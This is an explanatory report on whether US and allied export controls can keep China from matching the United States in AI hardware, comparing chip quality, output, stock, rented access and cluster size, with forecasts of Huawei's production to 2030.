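# Can export controls keep China from matching the United States in AI hardware?

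## What does hardware parity mean, and what do the export controls deny?

Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad without a government licence. Since 2019 the United States and several allies have used them to keep the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make such chips, out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. The Chinese government has responded with heavy subsidies to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

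Chips matter because developers train and run large AI models on many processors at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes the whole American advantage in AI to computing power, and judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. However, a lead in hardware is not the same as a lead in AI. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that the controls had set Chinese chipmaking back badly but had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models.

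### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI chip starts as a design. Engineers at Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon in the United States, or at Huawei in China, lay out the circuits with specialised software. This software comes from American firms such as Cadence, and MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy, counts it among the industry's chokepoints.

These companies send their AI chip designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, according to *AI chip supply chain constraints* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks computing power. China's best foundry is the partly state-owned Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

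Foundries group their manufacturing processes into generations called nodes, which they name in nanometres (14, 7, 5, 3). The number once described a real feature of the transistor. It is now closer to a brand name, but a smaller number still means denser transistors, and so more computing from the same area and power. TSMC makes Nvidia's recent chips on processes in the 3 to 5 nm class. American law sets its threshold at a much earlier generation. A logic chip counts as "advanced-node" at 16/14 nm or below, or if its transistors are nonplanar (three-dimensional), according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

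A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting a pattern of light onto a wafer, a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use wavelengths down to 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, which cost over $100 million each. The most advanced ones are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons, according to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, a Reuters report by Shah, Dey and Peverieri from June 2026.

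A foundry without EUV can print finer features than a single DUV exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning. The extra exposures take more time and money and add chances for error, but SMIC has produced 7 nm chips without EUV since July 2021, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Chipmaking also requires machines that deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the result. CSIS traced SMIC's trouble in expanding 7 nm production to a shortage of American tools for those steps, while SMIC had lithography machines to spare.

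Some of the chips on every wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield. CSIS's figures allow an estimate of how many of Huawei's Ascend processors one wafer produces. A wafer holds about 80 dies (the bare rectangles of silicon) of the Ascend 910B. At a yield of 20 percent, which CSIS's sources reported for SMIC in early 2025, 16 of them are fully functional. The later 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for 8 processors. About a quarter of the assembled units fail during packaging, which leaves 6. The Financial Times reported a yield nearer 40 percent at about the same time, which would leave 12, but CSIS's sources disputed that figure.

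Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one than a small chip. SMIC's yields were 50 to 70 percent on phone processors when they were 20 percent on the larger Ascend. A low yield is not by itself a sign of failure. When Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, only about 41.5 percent were free of defects.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside it and feeds it data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply HBM. Its share of the four big American designers' spending on chip components rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). China's main candidate to supply HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies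 (CXMT).

Packaging joins the logic die to the memory stacks. TSMC's process, called CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The foundry makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. A shortage at any step delays the whole chip. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory became the main bottleneck.

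The last step is assembly. Contract manufacturers build the chips into servers; *Everything NVIDIA Depends On*, from an investor's blog by stockswithpawan, names Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Inventec, all Taiwanese. Data-centre operators wire thousands of those servers into a cluster that can work on one model.

The hardware that people call American comes from several countries. A typical Nvidia processor has an American design, Taiwanese fabrication and packaging, and largely Korean memory, and the chips are made with Dutch, Japanese and American machines. The United States cannot deny China much of this technology alone, as its officials discovered in 2019, when SMIC was about to get its first EUV machine. American rules at the time let the government demand a licence for foreign goods only if American parts made up more than 25 percent of their value. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed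 Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* cites a source who said that the Commerce Department had audited ASML's machine and found it below the threshold.

The United States could then only try to persuade the Dutch government. A deputy national security adviser gave the Dutch prime minister an intelligence report on what might happen if China got the technology. eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography* reports that ASML's export licence expired on 30 June 2019 and the Dutch government did not renew it. The American ambassador later confirmed the pressure on the record, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

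### Five measures of parity

Adding up different kinds of chips requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100e value by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

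Epoch AI calls H100 equivalents (H100e) an imperfect proxy because they rest on paper specifications. Two cases in the CSIS study show how the measure can mislead. After the first chip controls, Nvidia sold China the A800, an A100 with the same processing power but a slower link to other chips. The two chips have the same H100e value, but the A800 performs worse in a large cluster. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly found that an Ascend 910C gives about 60 percent of an H100's performance when it runs a finished model, but is unattractive for training a new one. A single conversion rate cannot reflect the chip's performance in both tasks.

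"Hardware parity" can mean equality on any of five measures:

- Chip: the performance of the best AI processor each side can make in quantity. Nvidia's H200, which is no longer its best, has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, by the comparison in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.
- Output: the computing power of all the AI chips each side's supply chain produces in a year. For the United States this means the coalition's chain, and for China it means chips made in China. The two million or more Ascend dies that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei's shell companies therefore do not count as Chinese output.
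- Stock: the computing power that a country's firms own, installed and not yet retired. Those TSMC dies do count here once Huawei has built them into working machines. An idle chip counts too, which matters in China, where press reports cited by AI Frontiers suggest that as much as 80 percent of AI chips may go unused. Because sales have grown so fast, chips from the last two years make up most of any stock.
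- Access: the computing power that a country's firms can reach by any route. It adds what they rent in data centres abroad, and it has to put back the smuggled chips that a stock estimate built from sales records misses. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ranks of AI-chip importers once Chinese firms that could not buy the chips began renting time on them.
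- Largest cluster: the most computing power that one developer can put to work on one model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* holds that this is the measure that counts. It projects 14.3 million AI accelerators for the United States against 4.6 million for China, and then argues that such totals mislead, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the leading American training runs.

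Which country is ahead can depend entirely on the measure used. In a hypothetical example, country A has the better chip and has been building data centres for years. Country B has a weaker chip but makes four times as many chips as A, and has only recently reached that scale. B's firms also rent 4 million H100e in third countries, and B's own machines are spread among dozens of owners.

| Measure | Country A | Country B | B relative to A |
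|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 4 H100e | 1 H100e | 25% |
| Output, per year | 1 million chips = 4 million H100e | 4 million chips = 4 million H100e | 100% |
| Stock | 10 million H100e | 5 million H100e | 50% |
| Access | 10 million H100e | 9 million H100e | 90% |
| Largest cluster | 1 million H100e | 0.1 million H100e | 10% |

A minister in B could truthfully announce parity in output even though a laboratory there has only a tenth as much hardware as a rival in A. B's firms also own only 5 million of the 9 million H100e they can use. They rent the other 4 million, and a new rule on rentals could end that access overnight.

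The table gives each gap as a ratio, but a gap can also be expressed as a lag in years. If A's stock has been doubling every year and B has half as much as A, then B has as much as A had a year ago.

Self-sufficiency is different from parity. A country is self-sufficient when domestic chips meet domestic demand, and demand can be small. Suppose B produced only 1 million H100e a year, and its buyers wanted no more than that because they were short of money or electricity. B would be self-sufficient with a quarter of A's output. The United States leads but is not self-sufficient, because it depends on Taiwan for fabrication. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies was working towards over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. That target is for independence from foreign suppliers, so China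 could reach it and still trail the United States on all five measures.

### What the controls deny, by date

Denial means keeping a rival from getting a technology by purchase, rental, theft or imitation. The main steps so far are these:

- June 2019: the Dutch government lets ASML's licence lapse, which denies China EUV machines. In June 2026 ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped one there.
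- 2020: an American blacklisting denies Huawei the use of TSMC's foundries.
- 7 October 2022: BIS denies China AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better, along with the equipment to make advanced chips at home.
- 17 October 2023: BIS denies the slowed-down A800 and H800 as well, and covers companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operate, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) sets out. A companion rule adds chipmaking machines, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch limits, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).
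- January 2024: Dutch controls on ASML's more capable DUV machines are in force, by the dating in Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024); CSIS dates them from mid-2023.
- 2 December 2024: BIS denies HBM, and more chipmaking equipment from third countries, under rules that claim authority over foreign goods made with American technology (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives the outline).
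- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Rule, denies Chinese designers the use of foreign foundries through shell companies.
- 15 January 2026: BIS loosens. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opens the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case licensing, and continues to deny anything more powerful. The US government takes a 25 percent fee on the sales, as JD Supra (2026) reports.
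- 19 November 2026: BIS denies Chinese firms the rental of large amounts of computing power abroad, a change that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers in detail.

The bans on selling finished chips limit China's stock of chips and its access to them. The bans on machines and memory act more slowly, limiting how good China's own chips are and how many it can make, and they are the ones that affect whether China can ever do without the coalition. Until November 2026, the rules on rented computing were the least settled part of the controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity as a service was not exporting anything.

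The officials behind these rules have mostly stopped short of claiming that the rules can permanently prevent parity. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the December 2024 rules aim to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. The H200 rule comes closest to a parity test. BIS writes that its conditions should keep the buying country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, so the rule caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number sold for use in America. CSIS expects that controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts.

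### "Optimal" and "indefinitely"

Whether optimal controls could prevent parity indefinitely depends on two words that each have two meanings.

"Optimal controls" can mean the best controls imaginable or the best that allied governments, companies and inspectors would really carry out. In the first case, every country that holds a chokepoint would act on the same day without warning, no chip would leak, and the rule-writers would foresee every evasion. The record since 2022 shows some of the gap between the two. BIS set its first chip limits on the assumption that Nvidia would need years to design a compliant product for China, but Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections. According to CSIS, officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023.

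Advance warning weakened the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The plan to restrict it leaked in August 2024 and took effect in December. By then Huawei had stockpiled enough for at least a year of production, according to CSIS's sources, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. The agency that polices American dual-use exports worldwide also has fewer than 600 employees. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists uneven enforcement among allies and the cost to American firms as other factors that weaken controls.

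Export controls can block chipmaking machines more easily than chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that the machines are heavy, come in small lots and are hard to install and maintain, while chips come by the million and are easy to hide. Enforcement might therefore be nearly perfect for EUV machines but far from perfect for processors.

Both meanings of "optimal" are useful. If China would reach parity even under the imaginary regime, no amount of diplomacy or enforcement can prevent it. If China would reach parity under the workable regime but not the imaginary one, the outcome depends on how much governments are willing to spend and to ask of their allies.

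Keeping China behind "indefinitely" could mean forever, in which case the claim fails as soon as China catches up, whether in 2032 or 2060. It could also mean for as long as the lead matters, which depends on what the lead is for. One answer, from CSIS, is that the controls buy time for American firms to be first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and to turn that into a more durable advantage. On that view, the controls have to hold only until American firms reach AGI, and China could catch up in hardware afterwards without harm. This works only if American firms do get there first and the resulting advantage outlasts their lead in chips. If either condition fails, the lead never stops mattering and the controls would have to hold forever.

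## How large is the gap, and how far could China narrow it by 2030?

The United States leads on all five measures in 2026, but the size of its lead varies widely. Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as powerful as Huawei's. The American side's yearly output is roughly 30 to 40 times China's. American firms can use roughly five to eight times as much computing power as Chinese firms, counting access by any route. This gap is smaller than the gap in output because Chinese firms still do much of their work on American-designed chips.

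### Chips and output in 2026

Epoch AI modelled the 2026 production of Huawei and Nvidia, the leading AI chip designers in the two countries. Huawei's flagship chip for the year is the Ascend 950. In 4-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format that developers use to run models cheaply, it can perform 2 quadrillion operations per second (2 petaflops). Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 petaflops, 6.75 times as much. In 8-bit arithmetic, the basis of the H100e, the Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On that comparison, Huawei is about four years behind.

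The 950 is also weaker than the chip it replaces. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing Huawei's own roadmap, took this as a possible sign that SMIC could not make powerful AI chips in quantity. Epoch AI's explanation is consistent with this. The older 910C joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. SMIC has to make most of the dies for the 950, so Huawei shrank them to about 400 square millimetres to get more working ones from each wafer.

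The gap looks smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the version of the 950 with fast memory and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth (how fast data reaches the processor) per dollar. The Huawei chip has no firm price, so these ratios could easily change.

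Nvidia also makes far more chips than Huawei. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 5.9 million chips from Nvidia and 1.5 million from Huawei. In computing power, Nvidia's chips amount to 23 million H100 equivalents and Huawei's to 0.88 million, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. At the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6 percent.

Epoch AI arrived at the Huawei figure by adding up the memory available to the company, since memory is the part in shortest supply:

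| Memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LPDDR, a slower type common in phones | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. The smuggling estimates are the weakest part. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, converted the excess into gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each, and calls the result speculative.

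About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory that China cannot count on getting again. Without that third, Huawei's 2026 output falls to about 0.5 million H100e, roughly 2 percent of Nvidia's.

### From two companies to two countries

Other Chinese companies also supply AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, puts 2026 supply at 1.6 million chips from Huawei, about 1 million from Alibaba and Baidu together, and 300,000 from Cambricon, a specialist AI chip designer. Total Chinese supply is as many as 3.5 million chips, but foreign factories make about 1 million of them, leaving 2.5 million made in China. If the other companies' chips were as powerful as Huawei's on average, those 2.5 million would equal about 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the computing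 power China produces, which implies a lower total of 1.1 million H100e.

The American total also includes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Their use of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gives a rough estimate of how much computing power they add. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026, and Chinese designers use very little of the rest. If the other buyers get about as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, the whole coalition produces around 44 million H100e in the year. That is 30 to 40 times China's output, so comparing Huawei with Nvidia somewhat understates the gap between the countries.

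The choice of denominator also explains some of the lower published figures. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest chips, which together will have less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The chip count matches the figure for the 950PR alone, and the comparison is with several American firms instead of one, so the estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's.

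### Stock and access

CSIS projected 14.3 million American and 4.6 million Chinese accelerators for the end of 2025, a US lead of about three to one. The projection used data from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. It counts weak and strong chips equally, and many of China's are weak. About 1.9 million of the Chinese total are chips that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, chiefly the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations says the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, so those 1.9 million chips add only about 0.3 million H100e.

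More than half of the 4.6 million chips are Nvidia's, and Huawei made the rest. The count leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centres. Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market by sales in 2025, according to Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research, who was interviewed in *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, and Beijing has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output.

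Chinese firms make up part of the shortage by renting computing power abroad. Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent of their AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at about a fifth as of November 2026, the lowest of the three estimates. ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third in April, before it rebuilt its model.

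Estimates differ less on how much computing power Chinese firms rent than on what share of their total it represents. ChinaTalk puts the rented amount at roughly 1.2 million H100e, and the Institute for Progress puts it at about 1 million. Chinese firms have access to a total of 6 million H100e if 1.2 million is a fifth of it, or 4 million if 1 million is a quarter.

No source gives an American total for the same date, but a rough estimate is possible. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold about 20 million H100e of chips from 2022 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI data in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Adding Nvidia's output for 2026 brings the total to 43 million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), put the American share of the world's installed AI computing power above 70 percent in September 2025.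 Seventy percent of 43 million is about 30 million H100e. That is five to eight times what Chinese firms can use, including the chips they rent, and about six to ten times what they own.

The rented chips matter more than their share suggests, because they tend to sit in larger clusters than domestic ones, which makes them better for training leading models. When ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the rented share rises from a fifth to a third. The rented chips are also newer. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which could only have rented or smuggled them.

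This supply is concentrated and easy to interrupt. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants. Sites there and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026. The American rule of November 2026 puts that growth in doubt. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that rented computing power would rise to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November. Tencent's president told investors that the curbs set "everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive raised the possibility of a smaller data-centre programme.

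ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule actually blocks would delay China's large clusters by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Even blocking all of it would therefore set China back only about a year, on a measure where it is already several years behind.

Prices show how scarce the hardware has become inside China. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of B300s sold there for $2.8 million in October 2026, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards during the year to cover the shortfall, although most of those cards suit only simpler work.

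### The largest cluster

CSIS argued that China could already assemble 100,000 processors in one place, as xAI had done in Memphis, and might keep pace as American clusters grew to several hundred thousand. This was plausible with foreign chips but is much harder with Huawei's own. By December 2025 the Memphis cluster had grown to the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Matching its processing power would take around 545,000 Ascend 950s. That is half of the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and more than all of those with high-bandwidth memory.

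The Chinese government could direct half a year's chip production to one laboratory, but it would have to take those chips from every other customer. Kok and colleagues report that DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest processors. The number of chips needed to match American firms is also rising, because those firms are building several larger data centres.

### Why memory limits China's output

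A stack of HBM begins as ordinary memory wafers. The manufacturer etches narrow vertical holes through each die and fills them with copper so that signals can pass between layers. It then grinds the wafers until they are a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, cuts them into dies, and bonds eight or twelve dies on top of one another.

Each added layer can ruin the whole stack, because thin dies can crack or warp, bonds can fail, and heat builds up in the middle. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that only 35 percent of the memory dies CXMT makes for its eight-layer HBM3 are good enough, and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly. The overall yield is therefore about 25 percent. The assembly figure implies that each layer succeeds about 96 percent of the time. At that rate, only 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly.

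CXMT has plenty of wafer capacity but has devoted little of it to HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000, though well behind Samsung's 720,000. At the end of 2025, only about 5,000 wafers a month went to HBM. Wang and colleagues expect this to rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, which would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1 percent in 2025 to 12 percent.

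The slow start has a commercial reason. A wafer of ordinary memory yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory extremely profitable. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. When it filed to list in Shanghai, it planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan on production lines and research, and the prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect Beijing to push the company towards HBM. State-backed investors from Hefei have supported CXMT since 2016, through almost a decade of losses, so profit has not been its only consideration.

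For two years Huawei avoided the problem by using foreign memory. Chinese firms had bought about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the ban of December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of these, or about 166 million gigabytes, went to Huawei. It estimates that Huawei used about 122 million gigabytes on chips made in late 2024 and 2025, including those that failed in packaging. The remaining 45 million or so are enough for 280,000 Ascend 910C chips. Smuggled memory from 2025 raises that to the 430,000 in the table above, at which point the stockpile runs out.

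Huawei responded by designing the 950PR, a chip that does not need HBM. Running a language model has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and rereads the model's parameters for each piece, so slow memory delays it. The 950PR uses slower memory and handles prefill. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode.

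In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that without smuggling, Huawei's production would fall. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Their estimate for Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's, but the new design, the 950PR, accounts for half of Huawei's expected units in 2026, so total production will nearly double instead of shrinking. Huawei gives up performance to get that volume, since the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

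Huawei also faces obstacles besides memory. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million 910C chips in 2026. Five million would equal about 4 million H100e, or a sixth of Nvidia's output.

### What changes by 2028

To track the bottleneck over time, Epoch AI estimated how much computing power Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone, without the stockpile, smuggling or slower memory. On that basis, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. Each ratio is Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM multiplied by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte.

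| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

China's memory output grows almost sevenfold in two years, as CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, add wafers and waste fewer of them. Nvidia's better chips cancel out most of the gain. By 2028 Nvidia will mainly be selling the Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to reach 38 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic. The global memory shortage is also pushing Nvidia to attach less memory to each processor. Early reports said the Rubin Ultra would have about 1,000 gigabytes, but Epoch AI now assumes 256.

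Huawei could save memory in the same way, but it would then need more logic dies for the same amount of memory. SMIC's factories could become the bottleneck, and they may already be close to that point. In 2025, Patel and colleagues thought a small share of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce a million Ascend dies. By November 2026, SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Epoch AI notes that its figures for Huawei are upper limits if logic or packaging runs short before memory does.

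Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. That is only slightly more than the 0.88 million Huawei is making in 2026, but most of the 2026 output relies on foreign HBM or slower memory, which the 2028 figure excludes.

These figures depend on timing as well as on CXMT's success. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's estimated wafer rate only at year-end, and that it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Together, these assumptions reduce the 2026 figure for Chinese HBM by a factor of four. A faster ramp would raise Huawei's output noticeably, but Epoch AI finds that the gap stays above 20 to 1 even at the extremes of its ranges.

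Smuggling would have to reach an enormous scale to narrow the gap much. If Huawei spent over $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could give it, it would produce the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

The performance gap between individual chips changes less steadily, because it depends on which company has launched a chip most recently. Nvidia's lead grows to about 17.5 times in 2027, when its Rubin chip is on sale and Huawei's best is still the Ascend 950. The lead should then fall to about nine times at the end of that year, when the Ascend 960 arrives with double the 950's performance. The Ascend 970 follows in late 2028 and should come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024, so the lag stays at about four years. Most of Huawei's improvement has to come from larger dies and packages, because SMIC's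 next process will make transistors only about 20 percent denser.

### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI roughly calculates that, under generous assumptions, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Some estimates put China's total memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of that year. Epoch AI raises this to 2 million and assigns 30 percent of it to HBM, which gives 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei's chips keep doubling in performance with each generation.

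That would be up to a twentyfold increase in four years, but it would still fall short of the 23 million that Nvidia is making in 2026, so Huawei would be more than four years behind in output. It would equal 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected production in 2028. Nvidia's output will probably keep growing after that, and if it only doubled by 2030, Huawei's output that year would be 6 to 9 percent of Nvidia's. With 1.4 million wafers a month instead of 2 million, and everything else unchanged, Huawei would make about 8 to 13 million H100e.

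The calculation treats the Ascend 980 as the only chip Huawei makes in 2030, and Huawei has not published that chip's specifications. Epoch AI presents the result as one scenario and gives no probability for it.

### Where the forecasts disagree

The Council on Foreign Relations published its forecast a year earlier, in December 2025, and reached similar shares using a different method. It multiplied the announced performance of each company's chips by assumed production.

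| Forecast of Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, middle case | under 3% | 1% | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 4% | 2% | – |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | under 4% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | about 0.5% | – | 1% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled | – | – | 11% |

The Council on Foreign Relations has probably underestimated how many chips Huawei can make. Its high case for 2025 was 800,000 chips, which it described as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now considers that number the most likely, and Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between the Council's middle case of 1 million and its high case of 2 million. The shares are similar because the Council also expected more chips from Nvidia,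 6.75 million in 2026 and over 10 million in 2027.

Sources disagree more seriously about the quality of Chinese memory. *Escape Velocity*, by the analyst firm Futurum, places China one generation behind, with CXMT shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026 and HBM4 on its roadmap for 2027. Wang and colleagues think CXMT is still struggling to produce a steady supply of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* supports them, citing Korean industry sources who said CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026. The evidence favours the more pessimistic view for now. However, Wang and colleagues see a growing chance that CXMT will skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E, and they expect a custom design by Huawei and CXMT to close the bandwidth gap.

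If Futurum is right, Chinese output would rise faster than Epoch AI expects, and Huawei's chips would handle decode better, but China would not necessarily be near parity. *Escape Velocity* asks in its subtitle when China's AI stack will "break free", which is a question about self-sufficiency. China is much closer to self-sufficiency than to parity. Tom's Hardware puts Chinese demand in 2026 at far above 5 million chips, and Chinese factories supply 2.5 million, less than half of that. However, demand could more than double in 2027, so the growth of China's AI companies also makes self-sufficiency harder to reach.

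American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the low Chinese spending mainly to a lack of chips to buy. If so, spending would rise quickly once supply improved, and today's budgets are not a separate limit on China's stock of AI chips.

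### Larger clusters

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 processors in one rack so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 processors across 16 racks. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will link 8,192, and the Atlas 960, due a year later, will link 15,488.

On paper, the 8,192 chips in a Huawei SuperPoD can perform about 16,400 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, as much as 17 of Nvidia's B300 racks. Those racks contain only about 1,200 processors, so Huawei needs nearly seven times as many chips, as well as more cables, switches and electricity. A system with more parts also breaks down more often. Nvidia had trouble at first manufacturing even its 72-chip racks.

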